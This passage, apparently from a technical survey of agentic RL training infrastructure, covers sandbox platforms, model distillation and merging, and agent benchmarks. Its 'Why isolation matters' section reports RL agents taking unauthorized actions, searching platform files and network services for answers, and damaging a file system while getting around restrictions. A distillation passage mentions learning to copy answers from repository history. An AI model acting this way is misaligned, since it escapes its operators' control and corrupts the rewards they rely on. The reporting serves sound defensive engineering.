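**Excluding crashes.** When a sandbox fails for reasons unrelated to the model, the team removes that attempt from its group. If more than half of the group remains, the team fills the gaps by repeating valid attempts. Otherwise, it drops the group. For example, if two of eight attempts crash, two of the six remaining attempts count twice. The K2 Team instead always discards the whole group.

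The GLM-5 Team calls the exact token record critical and reports that the changes made training more stable. But it gives no values for $K$ or $\tau$, so readers cannot tell how old the training data typically was or how many attempts were thrown away.

### How interruptions favour short attempts

DeepSeek's scheduler can stop any job on its GPU cluster at any time to make room for a more urgent one, and hardware failures can also interrupt jobs. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the simplest response, restarting unfinished attempts from the beginning, "mathematically incorrect" because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption.

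Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption for every 1,000 tokens. An attempt of 10,000 tokens then finishes without one with probability $0.99^{10} = 0.90$, while an attempt of 100,000 tokens does so with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. If the model is equally likely to make a short or a long attempt, and the system restarts until one finishes, the share of short attempts in the training data is

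$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.904}{0.5 \times 0.904 + 0.5 \times 0.366} = 0.71.$$

The even mix of short and long attempts has become 71 to 29, and the average length has fallen from 55,000 tokens to about 36,000, although the model has not changed. DeepSeek says that training on such data makes the model more prone to short outputs, but does not report how large the effect is. GRPO's baseline should weaken the effect, since short and long attempts that succeed equally often would get no net push in either direction. But the model would still get less practice at tasks that need long attempts.

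To remove the bias, DeepSeek's system logs each token as soon as the model generates it. Before a planned interruption, the system also saves the KV cache, so the attempt can later continue from the next token. If a hardware failure destroys the cache, the system rebuilds it by running the model over the logged tokens, which is much faster than generating them again one at a time. Restarting with the same random seed would also remove the bias if the software were fully deterministic, but the model would have to regenerate all the tokens from before the interruption.

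GLM-5's staleness rule can also favour short attempts, even if nothing is interrupted. Suppose the generating GPUs receive new weights every 20 minutes and the threshold $\tau$ is 3. Attempts of 80 minutes or more would always be too old by the time they finished, so the model would never train on them. A higher $\tau$ would keep those attempts but allow older data, so it matters that the report doesn't give its value.

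The environment also needs a log. If an agent runs a command that adds a line to a file, and the system reruns that command after an interruption, the file will contain the line twice. *DeepSeek-V4* avoids this with a second log, which records every command run in a sandbox and its result. When training resumes, the system returns the recorded results of completed commands instead of running those commands again.

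Before DeepSeek-V4.1, DeepSeek ran the agent loop inside the GPU job, so the loop was lost when the job stopped. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has since simplified this by running the loop on the sandbox platform, outside the GPUs that the scheduler can reclaim. The platform keeps the complete state of the attempt, so a restarted GPU job can reconnect to it without replaying anything.

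### Where the sandboxes run

A sandbox platform has to start environments in bursts and then keep them alive while they do almost nothing. DeepSeek's platform, DSec, offers four types behind one programming interface:

| Type | What it provides | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | A container that is already running and is reused | Short scripts, GPU programs |
| Container | Separate files and processes, but a shared operating-system kernel | Software repair, general tool use |
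| MicroVM | A small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel | Security tasks, computer use |
| Full virtual machine | A complete operating system | Android, graphical software |

The operating-system kernel is the core program that controls the machine, and is unrelated to the GPU kernels discussed earlier. Sandbox types further down the table isolate the agent more strongly but start more slowly and use more memory.

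One unit of DSec has about 160 machines. Huang and colleagues report that it serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 running at once and more than 5,000 starting per second. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes. If the average sandbox lasted half an hour, about 62,000 would be running on average, far below the peak. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), training that model raised demand to millions of sandboxes at once, which DeepSeek handles by dividing its machines among several units.

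Starting so many different environments would overload the network if each machine first downloaded each environment in full. The environments in use during one week took up more than 130 TB, but in a sample of container images, tasks read only 4% to 13% of the data. DSec therefore fetches files when a program first opens them. When Huang and colleagues tested this with a burst of 8,192 containers on ten machines, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than an hour when the machines downloaded complete images. DSec also stores the operating system, the task's repository and the agent's tools as separate layers, so an update to one tool doesn't require rebuilding every environment that contains it.

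A running sandbox is mostly idle, waiting for the model to write. Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting in samples from Amazon's training runs, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports up to about 98% for Moonshot. The three companies handle this idle time differently.

DeepSeek can fit 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine because about 90% of its sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor time they request. Memory is harder to share, because a sandbox keeps its files and processes in memory while it waits. DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox system, lets microVMs share one copy of common data and takes back memory they no longer use. When the scheduler stops a GPU job, DSec pauses that job's sandboxes and moves their memory to disk.

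Moonshot's platform, AgentENV, can pause individual sandboxes, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. Saving a checkpoint takes 133 milliseconds and resuming takes 49, so if the model writes for ten seconds between commands, the two steps add less than 2% to the turn. AgentENV is fast partly because it copies only the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint. The public description of kvcache-ai's *AgentENV* gives similar times, with pauses under 100 milliseconds and resumes under 50. The platform uses microVMs because aggressive agents had crashed the shared kernel under containers. Training and evaluating Kimi K3 took 51,219,741 sandboxes, built from about 1.5 million images.

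The same mechanism can fork a sandbox, which means starting several independent copies from one saved state. Moonshot scores attempts in disposable copies made this way. Open Source For You reports that AgentENV can make up to 16 copies of a running sandbox on one machine.

Forks could also help with credit assignment in software repair, where different attempts rarely reach the same state, as GiGPO requires. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can fork a sandbox partway through an attempt, so a trainer can try several next steps from the same files and processes. It saves checkpoints while the model is generating text, so the agent does not wait for them.

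Amazon's platform, Sandman, reserves the full processor and memory allowance of every sandbox for its whole life. It created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 running at once. Each typically reserves 8 GiB of memory. DSec's unit has about 250 TB of memory, or roughly 0.7 GB for each of its 380,000 sandboxes at peak. Reserving resources ties up much more hardware per sandbox, but it makes an agent's test results depend less on the load from other sandboxes on the same machine.

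Yan and colleagues also describe failures that have little to do with processing power. In one set of runs, requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 when two runs started together. Such a burst can overload the services that assign network addresses even if machines are free, so Sandman spaces out its requests. In a test with 10,000 requests, it had half the sandboxes ready in 116 seconds and all of them in 308, compared with 547 seconds for a tuned open-source alternative. A sandbox could also start after the program that requested it had cancelled the request. In one stress test, 5,904 of these abandoned sandboxes stayed in place until the whole job ended. Sandman now tracks each request until it has delivered or deleted the sandbox.

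Platform faults can also change rewards. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference solutions for SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them. Eleven of these changed when the sandbox had no internet access. An agent that wrote the same correct code would have earned a 1 in one sandbox and a 0 in another. An early version of Sandman could report a failed command as successful, and the records do not show how often it did.

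Sandman now grades each software repair in a separate sandbox with declared settings, and it checks those settings before grading. The trainer copies over only the agent's code changes and restores the official tests. Before training, it also confirms that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty solution fails. Two tasks in SWE-bench Verified failed this check because their tests passed without any code changes.

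### Training inside real harnesses

Models learn habits specific to the harness they train in, as the WorkForge experiment with Claude Code and OpenClaw showed. Developers therefore want to train in the harnesses people use. But these are finished products that send requests to a model over the network, and they contain no training code.

The solution is to have the harness send its requests to a server in the training system. The server accepts them in the usual format, passes them to the model in training, and records the requests and responses. *GLM-5*'s gateway does this, which is also how it gets the exact tokens. MiniMax's system works the same way, and the harness needs no changes.

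Developers also have to decide where the harness runs. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, DeepSeek has put the harness and its tools together in the sandbox, with a separate container to manage them. This is close to how a coding agent runs on a user's computer. Amazon keeps its agent programs outside the sandbox and sends each command in, which adds a median of 2 milliseconds per command. That delay is negligible next to the time the model takes to write, and the agent's commands cannot easily interfere with a harness on another machine.

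Moonshot varies the harness during training. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes interchangeable parts for tools, instructions, context management, memory and sub-agents. Moonshot can assemble these into the equivalent of Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw or its own Kimi Code, and it uses different combinations for different groups of tasks. This should make the model less dependent on any one harness, though the article doesn't compare it with a model trained in only one.

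### Why isolation matters

An agent with a terminal can try things its developers never considered. The ROME team reported that, during RL, its agent took unauthorized actions that no task required.

Huang and colleagues report similar problems at DeepSeek, where agents searched the platform's own files and nearby network services for answers. After DeepSeek restricted access, one agent damaged the file system while trying to get around the restrictions. Other failures were accidents, such as ordinary commands that crashed the kernel or produced tens of gigabytes of output. On a machine with thousands of sandboxes, a kernel crash can ruin many unrelated attempts.

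DSec now limits which files and internal connections an agent can use, even if the agent has administrator rights in its sandbox. Each task also has a list of permitted network destinations, which can change between stages. A task might need to download packages during setup but not afterward. Agents that build environments use separate accounts from agents that train in them, and DeepSeek removes leftover files so that reference answers do not end up in the finished environment. Huang and colleagues say these controls address only part of the problem.

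Isolation can also fail even when the agent behaves normally. When Amazon's engineers checked an earlier version of Sandman, they found that an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes, including those used for grading, where it could have changed a reward. In another check, six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could all reach the internet, because the software that started them had not installed the block. Sandman now requires a separate access token for each sandbox and applies the label only after installing the block. But its containers still share a kernel, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that it would withstand a malicious program on the same machine.

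## Combining separately trained specialists into one model

Reinforcement learning works best when the rewards and settings suit the task, and an agent's tasks differ widely. The K2 Team, for example, trained its five specialists with different context lengths, numbers of attempts per task and kinds of reward.

Attempts also take different amounts of time, so *K2-Horizon* trained its agentic specialists fully asynchronously and dropped any attempt containing tokens from a policy more than five versions old. A single training run on all tasks would need one compromise for each of these settings.

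Training could also improve one skill at the expense of another. In Wu and colleagues' study, RL on travel planning with a detailed reward made the model worse at answering questions with a search tool.

Many developers therefore train copies of one model separately as specialists, then combine them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes twelve. The copies can train in parallel, and a developer can redo one without repeating the others. One specialist can cover several subjects. The K2 Team trained its reasoning specialist on maths, science, logic and single-turn coding together because these tasks need similar conditions.

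### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a task and a specialist, acting as its teacher, reads the attempt. At every position the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *DeepSeek-V4* defines the loss as

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right).$$

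- $\pi_\theta$ is the student, the only model whose weights change.
- $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $N$ is the number of specialists. DeepSeek used more than ten.
- $w_i$ is the specialist's weight, which usually reflects its importance.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they match.

At one position, if the student gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q(v)$, the divergence is

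$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This direction is called reverse KL because the average uses the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. It heavily penalises a student that gives high probability to tokens the teacher gives very low probability. It also requires attempts by the student, so training corrects the student in situations that its own actions produced.

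The formula sums over all the specialists, but DeepSeek explains that the student learns from the one relevant to the task, such as the maths specialist for a maths problem.

Suppose the student has just read the error report in the `stats.py` example. Its next token will begin either an edit, with probability 0.8, or a search for other uses of the function, with probability 0.2. The coding specialist gives each a probability of 0.5. The divergence is

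$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training reduces this by moving probability from the edit to the search.

A model trained with GRPO would need several attempts, some successful and some not, to learn that searching helps. Distillation provides a training signal at every token of a single attempt, even if the model fails the task every time, so Motif 3's developers generated only one attempt per prompt.

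### The full vocabulary or a single token

Another method takes less computation because it uses only the token that the student wrote. In the example, the estimate is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ if the student wrote the edit token and $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ if it wrote the search token. Over many samples, these estimates average to the correct 0.193, but their standard deviation is 0.55, almost three times as large. DeepSeek says that such noise often makes training unstable, so it computes the sum over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

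Storing that many numbers per position for every teacher would take too much space. DeepSeek instead stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer, which is much smaller, and recomputes the full set of scores when it needs them. It loads the teachers' weights from central storage on demand and sorts each batch by teacher, so only one teacher's final scoring layer has to be in GPU memory at a time.

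DeepSeek gives no figures for the benefit. Motif 3's developers had also built full-vocabulary distillation but chose to use only the sampled token's probability.

Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, provide indirect evidence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student on maths problems and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. Using only the sampled token, the student scored 40.7%. Using its 16 most probable tokens instead reduced noise but ignored the rest of the vocabulary, so the score was still 40.7%. Combining the two, with the sampled token correcting for what the top 16 leave out, raised the score to 45.1%, compared with the teacher's 47.7%. An exact sum over the vocabulary would avoid both the noise and the omission, but Meng and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to test.

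### Kimi K3's nine teachers

Moonshot trained nine teacher models for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that each of the student model's attempts goes to the teacher with the matching domain and effort. Without the match on effort, one teacher might encourage checking an answer at length while another discouraged it.

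Moonshot treats distillation as RL with a reward for every token, which lets it reuse its RL system, including paused attempts. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, clipped to a fixed range. In the example above, the reward would be −0.47 for the edit token and +0.92 for the search token. If the student wrote a token to which it gave probability 0.5 and the teacher gave one in a million, the unclipped reward would be −13.1, and that token could dominate the update. Clipping prevents this but distorts the average slightly. The article does not give the range.

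Neither reward measures whether the student's attempt succeeded. If the coding teacher learned during RL to copy answers from a repository's history, the student can learn to do the same. Motif 3's developers switched the verifiers off during distillation. MiMo-V2-Flash, another open-weight model, can combine the teachers' signal with outcome rewards, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) instead uses a method called reward extrapolation, which produced a single student that outperformed all of its domain teachers.

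On-policy distillation also needs live environments for agentic tasks, since the student has to act in them. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares this method with training on the specialists' recorded successes, which requires no new attempts but covers only the situations the specialists reached.

### Merging the weights

The K2 Team combined its five specialists by calculating with their weights, which took a few minutes and required no further training. All five started from the same mid-training checkpoint, with weights $W_0$. Training specialist $i$ changed these weights to $W_i$, an update of $\tau_i = W_i - W_0$.

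A plain average dilutes these updates. If only the search specialist changed a weight, by +0.04, averaging over five specialists leaves a change of +0.008. The team's method for most of the weights, called RAM, averages only over the specialists that changed the weight:

$$W_{\star,j} = W_{0,j} + \frac{1}{|A_j|} \sum_{i \in A_j} \tau_{i,j},$$

where $A_j$ is the set of specialists that changed weight $j$ by more than 0.00001. The search specialist's change keeps its full size of +0.04. If the tool-use specialist also changed that weight, by +0.02, the merged change is +0.03. A weight that no specialist changed stays as it was.

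RAM suits the parts of the model that only some tokens use. The largest K2-Horizon model is a mixture-of-experts network, in which a router sends each token to 8 of 192 subnetworks in a layer. Other parts, such as the attention matrices, process every token, so all five specialists changed them. For these the team used a second method, ISO-merger, which begins by splitting each matrix into three factors:

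$$W_0 = U_0 \Sigma_0 V_0^\top.$$

$V_0$ contains the matrix's input directions, $U_0$ the corresponding output directions, and $\Sigma_0$ the strength with which the matrix maps each input direction to its output direction. RL rotated these directions by a median of only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the specialist. Changes to the strengths contributed little, as the team lost a median of only 1.4% of the update when it rebuilt each specialist with the original strengths.

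ISO-merger therefore keeps $\Sigma_0$ and combines the changes in direction:

$$U_\star = \operatorname{polar}\Big(U_0 + \sum_i c_i\, \Delta U_i\Big), \quad V_\star = \operatorname{polar}\Big(V_0 + \sum_i c_i\, \Delta V_i\Big), \quad W_\star = U_\star \Sigma_0 V_\star^\top.$$

$\Delta U_i$ and $\Delta V_i$ are specialist $i$'s changes. The coefficients $c_i$ keep the sum from counting a change several times when several specialists share it. The polar step replaces the sum with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, as the factorisation requires.

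The table shows the model's results after RL, after merging and after the SFT round that followed. The "gain kept" column is the merged model's improvement over the starting checkpoint divided by the specialist's improvement.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Specialist | Merged | Gain kept | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 270% | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 65% | 34.0 |
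| GDPval (professional work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 104% | – |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 89% | 32.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 158% | – |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 347% | 74.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | – | 46.1 | – | 70.2 |

The clearest loss is in customer service, where about a third of the specialist's gain disappeared. The merged model beat the relevant specialist on four benchmarks, which suggests that skills from one specialist helped with another's tasks. The highest percentages are also partly due to small specialist gains, such as 3.3 points on BrowseComp. Scores on Terminal-Bench improved although no specialist had trained for it.

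These measurements don't show that merging is better than distillation, because the K2 Team did not combine the same five specialists in any other way.

The merged model still struggled in some areas, including with unfamiliar harnesses, and the team addressed these gaps with the SFT stage described earlier. SFT took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training. It added 12 points on HLE, compared with 4.1 from RL and merging. The team didn't publish a 375-billion-parameter model with the same SFT but no RL, so the final scores don't show how much the specialists contributed.

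### Training on everything at once

Joint RL avoids the extra stage. A single model practises all the tasks, and verifiers score its results directly, so no teacher limits what it can learn. *Kimi K2* used a joint RL stage with real and synthetic environments. In February 2026, *Kimi K2.5* still favoured joint training for text and vision, arguing that each improves the other and that joint training avoids conflict between them. This is Moonshot's own account, and it concerns two kinds of input, so it may not apply to skills such as coding and customer service. By July, Moonshot had moved to separate teachers for Kimi K3.

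DeepSeek replaced mixed RL with distillation. It says distillation practically avoids the performance loss common in mixed RL and weight merging, but provides no comparison alongside this claim.

### A controlled comparison

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, tested all three approaches from one starting point. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, then used RL to train three copies of it on maths, coding and instruction following. They scored every combined model on the same six benchmarks, two for each domain:

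| Model | Maths | Coding | Instructions | Average | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 0% |
| Averaged weights | 20.0 | 19.8 | 43.9 | 27.9 | 33% |
| Plain distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 36% |
| Mixed RL | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 29.0 | 49% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 72% |
| Improved distillation | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 83% |
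| Three separate specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 | 100% |

Task arithmetic merges specialists by adding up their updates and multiplying the sum by a constant, $W_\star = W_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$. Averaging three models is the same calculation with $\lambda = 1/3$, so the gap between the two merged models probably comes from dilution, which RAM was designed to avoid. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) also combined maths, coding and instruction-following specialists, and its plain average kept 31% of the gain, close to the 33% here.

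Plain distillation did worse than mixed RL and much worse than task arithmetic. This is evidence against a general claim that distillation avoids the losses of the other methods, but it does not refute DeepSeek's claim about its own models. Those models are far larger and learned from the full vocabulary, while Gao and colleagues used only the student's 16 most probable tokens. Gao and colleagues' tasks also involved no tools, so the ranking could change for agents. Improved distillation beat task arithmetic by less than a point, and that result comes from one student model.

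### Why distillation from several teachers fails

The largest problem was how the training signal was divided among the domains. The teachers were not the problem, since the three students together kept 88% of the gain when Gao and colleagues distilled each teacher into its own student. Disagreement between teachers didn't appear to be the main cause either.

The loss is a sum over tokens, so domains with long answers dominate it. For example, if 20 answers have 300 tokens each and 80 have 8,000 each, the short answers supply only 0.9% of the tokens. Instruction-following tasks made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that affected the weights. Instruction following stopped improving first and fell furthest behind, scoring 6.2 points below the student trained only by the instruction-following teacher. A mixture of short customer-service replies and long coding sessions could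 have the same problem.

Gao and colleagues corrected this by giving each domain a target share of the token weight. They found two further causes. First, the student catches up with some teachers sooner than others, so they shift weight towards the domains with the largest remaining gaps. An earlier attempt to equalise the rewards instead shifted weight towards domains the student had nearly mastered, and training collapsed at step 74. Second, the rewards depend on the student's current probabilities, so they go out of date when the trainer makes several updates from one batch. Recomputing those probabilities before each update fixes this with little overhead.

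Distillation can fail with a single teacher too. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trained the same student models with different teachers. Students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved substantially when they learned from models of their own size that had been trained further with RL. They gained little from larger models in the same family, even though these scored higher on benchmarks.

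To explain this, Hong and colleagues split the squared size of the average gradient into three factors, $P \times A \times C$. $P$ measures how much the student and teacher disagree, $A$ measures how strongly the student's weights respond to the disagreement, and $C$ measures how well the updates from different positions agree in direction. A student can disagree strongly with its teacher and still learn little if its weights respond weakly or the updates cancel out. The RL-trained teachers disagreed with the student mostly about how to manage the reasoning, for example at the start of a sentence. The larger teachers' strongest disagreements were more often about technical content, such as digits.

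This result is encouraging for developers who combine their own specialists, since those teachers usually share the student's size and starting point.

In the other type of failure, the student changes but its output gets worse. For example, it might learn to write "wait" and reconsider as often as its teacher does, without being able to find the mistake. Its attempts then grow longer and less coherent, and the teacher's corrections can't fix them. Hong and colleagues found that first training a weak student on the teacher's recorded attempts could prevent this. After enough of this initial training, on-policy distillation substantially improved results on competition maths, although the initial training alone had barely raised accuracy.

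Merging can also provide a better starting point for distillation. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) describes a method that combines the specialists by task arithmetic, then uses on-policy distillation to close the remaining gaps. It measures the gap in each domain with verifiers and adjusts the strength of distillation accordingly. For its smallest model, the K2 Team also merged two specialists by task arithmetic, then distilled from several teachers instead of using SFT.

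## How agentic performance is tested

A benchmark for agents has the same parts as a training environment: tasks, starting states, tools and a verifier. The tester runs a finished model on the tasks and usually reports the share it passes. Competing models and training methods often differ by only a few points, so it matters what a test checks and how the tester runs it.

### What each kind of test checks

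The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began by testing individual tool calls. According to Lambert, such tests check for valid JSON and an exact match with the expected tool name and arguments. In the `stats.py` example, this kind of test could confirm that the model sent the right command to the terminal, but not that the repair worked. Correct syntax is therefore only weak evidence that a model is a good agent. Before Tang and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-8B did well on BFCL's single-turn problems but failed most τ²-bench tasks.

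The τ-bench family tests agents in dialogue. A language model plays a customer, the agent reads and changes a database through tools, and a verifier checks the outcome. The agent has to find out what the customer wants and follow the company's rules.

SWE-bench checks software repairs by running tests. Its Verified version contains 500 tasks that people have checked. SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE are harder successors. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as recovering records from a damaged database. It runs tests in the container after the work is finished.

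BrowseComp consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. MCP-Atlas and Toolathlon test whether an agent can choose and combine tools from many real servers. GDPval tests whether a model can create the kinds of files that professionals produce, such as reports and spreadsheets.

GDPval has no single correct answer, so the testing company Artificial Analysis gives models an Elo rating in its version, GDPval-AA. Elo ratings come from comparing outputs in pairs. On the usual scale, a model rated $d$ points higher should win a share of comparisons equal to

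$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 92 points, for example, means winning about 63% of the time.

### Scores in 2026

The table gives scores for strong open-weight and closed models, published between June and autumn 2026. The scores come from *K2-Horizon*, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, *DeepSeek-V4* and Moonshot's release post for *Kimi K3*, with further closed-model scores from R&D World (2026) and InfoQ (2026). All are percentages except the Elo ratings in the last row.

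| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 48.0 (Qwen3.8-27B) | 37.3 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 95.5 (Claude Mythos 5) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.2 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 74.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 90.6 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 89.1 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.9 (GLM-5.3) | 57.9 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 (Kimi K3) | 93.3 (Claude Mythos 5, several agents) |
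| MCP-Atlas | 84.2 (Kimi K3) | 84.7 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 73.2 (Kimi K3) | 77.9 (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,668 (Kimi K3) | 1,760 (Claude Fable 5) |

On BFCL v4, the K2 Team reports 67.0% for its model with 7 billion parameters and 65.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Models are closest to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores 95.5% fails about 22 of the 500 tasks, and some of those failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and BrowseComp also have little room left for higher scores. MCP-Atlas has more room, but it barely separates the leading models. The six in Moonshot's table all score between 82.6% and 84.7%.

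A test near its ceiling can hide large differences. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports scores for the same models on three versions of Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
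| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 |

All six models score within three points of each other on version 2.1, but Claude Opus 5 solves about four times as many tasks as Kimi K3 on version 4.0. DeepSeek attributes its gap on version 4.0 to scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Developers have also had more time to build training data that resembles the older tasks. The version 2.1 scores therefore do not show that open-weight models have caught up on difficult terminal work.

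Small differences in any of these tables mean little. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so at a score of 90% the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 3 points. Repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce the noise from randomness in the model's behaviour, but they don't enlarge the sample of tasks. The same closed model can also get different scores from different testers. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table, which Vellum reproduces, and 39.9% in DeepSeek's.

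### One success or every success

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, pass@4 is $1-0.3^4 = 99\%$ and pass^4 is $0.7^4 = 24\%$.

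Pass@k is useful when someone can easily pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests could ask for four patches and keep one that passes. In customer service, each customer gets one attempt, and a wrong refund can't be discarded afterwards. τ-bench therefore uses pass^k to measure reliability.

Testers estimate both quantities from a limited number of attempts. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeed, the unbiased estimates are

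$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is $15/70 = 21\%$. Substituting the observed success rate of 75% into $p^4$ gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

Testers have to calculate pass@4 and pass^4 for each task before averaging, because the average success rate does not determine them. For example, an agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 70% on both metrics. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each task would get the same ordinary benchmark score, but its pass@4 would be higher and its pass^4 lower because its result on any task can change between attempts.

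### How the set-up changes the score

Lambert describes benchmark scores as results for a model and a harness together. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* measures how much the harness matters by running one model in eight configurations, with the same tasks and sampling settings:

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
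| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, programs as actions | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between harnesses, which is fair in that no harness made the model fail badly. But DeepSWE scores varied by 8.7 points across harnesses, more than enough to reorder the leading models. Scores from four versions of Claude Code differed by at most 1.4 points, so random variation probably explains little of that range. The two best configurations are also the simplest, since they give the model only a terminal.

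Developers often compare models in different harnesses. DeepSWE's official set-up requires mini-SWE, but for Terminal-Bench 2.1 DeepSeek used its own Minimal harness, which gave the highest of the eight scores. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own Kimi Code for its Terminal-Bench comparison and took each competitor's best published score in any harness. This shows what each model can do in favourable conditions, but it doesn't separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's. GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% in Claude Code, according to Moonshot's table, and 77.9% in the Artificial Analysis set-up that the K2 Team used.

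A harness can also give the model a second chance after a mistake. Terminus 2, a common harness for Terminal-Bench, rejects any response it cannot parse and prompts the model for another. The K2 Team's largest model averaged 3.26 rejections per attempt after merging, but only 0.11 after fine-tuning on examples from this harness. Some of the fine-tuned model's higher score may therefore come from learning the format. A harness that stopped at the first response it could not parse would have penalised the merged model much more.

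Every test also limits the length of a run. *DeepSeek-V4* ran its coding tests in an in-house harness with a terminal and a file editor, and allowed 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. For Toolathlon-Verified, the K2 Team allowed the same amount of context but only 100 steps. The team's 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 256,000 tokens of context and 39.1% with about 65,000. On τ³-Banking, the shorter context limit made no difference.

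Time limits can matter even more on large projects. On FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of difficult software projects, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 10.5% with a one-hour limit and 28.2% with a 20-hour limit. With a team of agents, it scored 13.5% and 32.9% at the same limits. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary, and the scores may be somewhat too high because it chose the best configurations it had observed.

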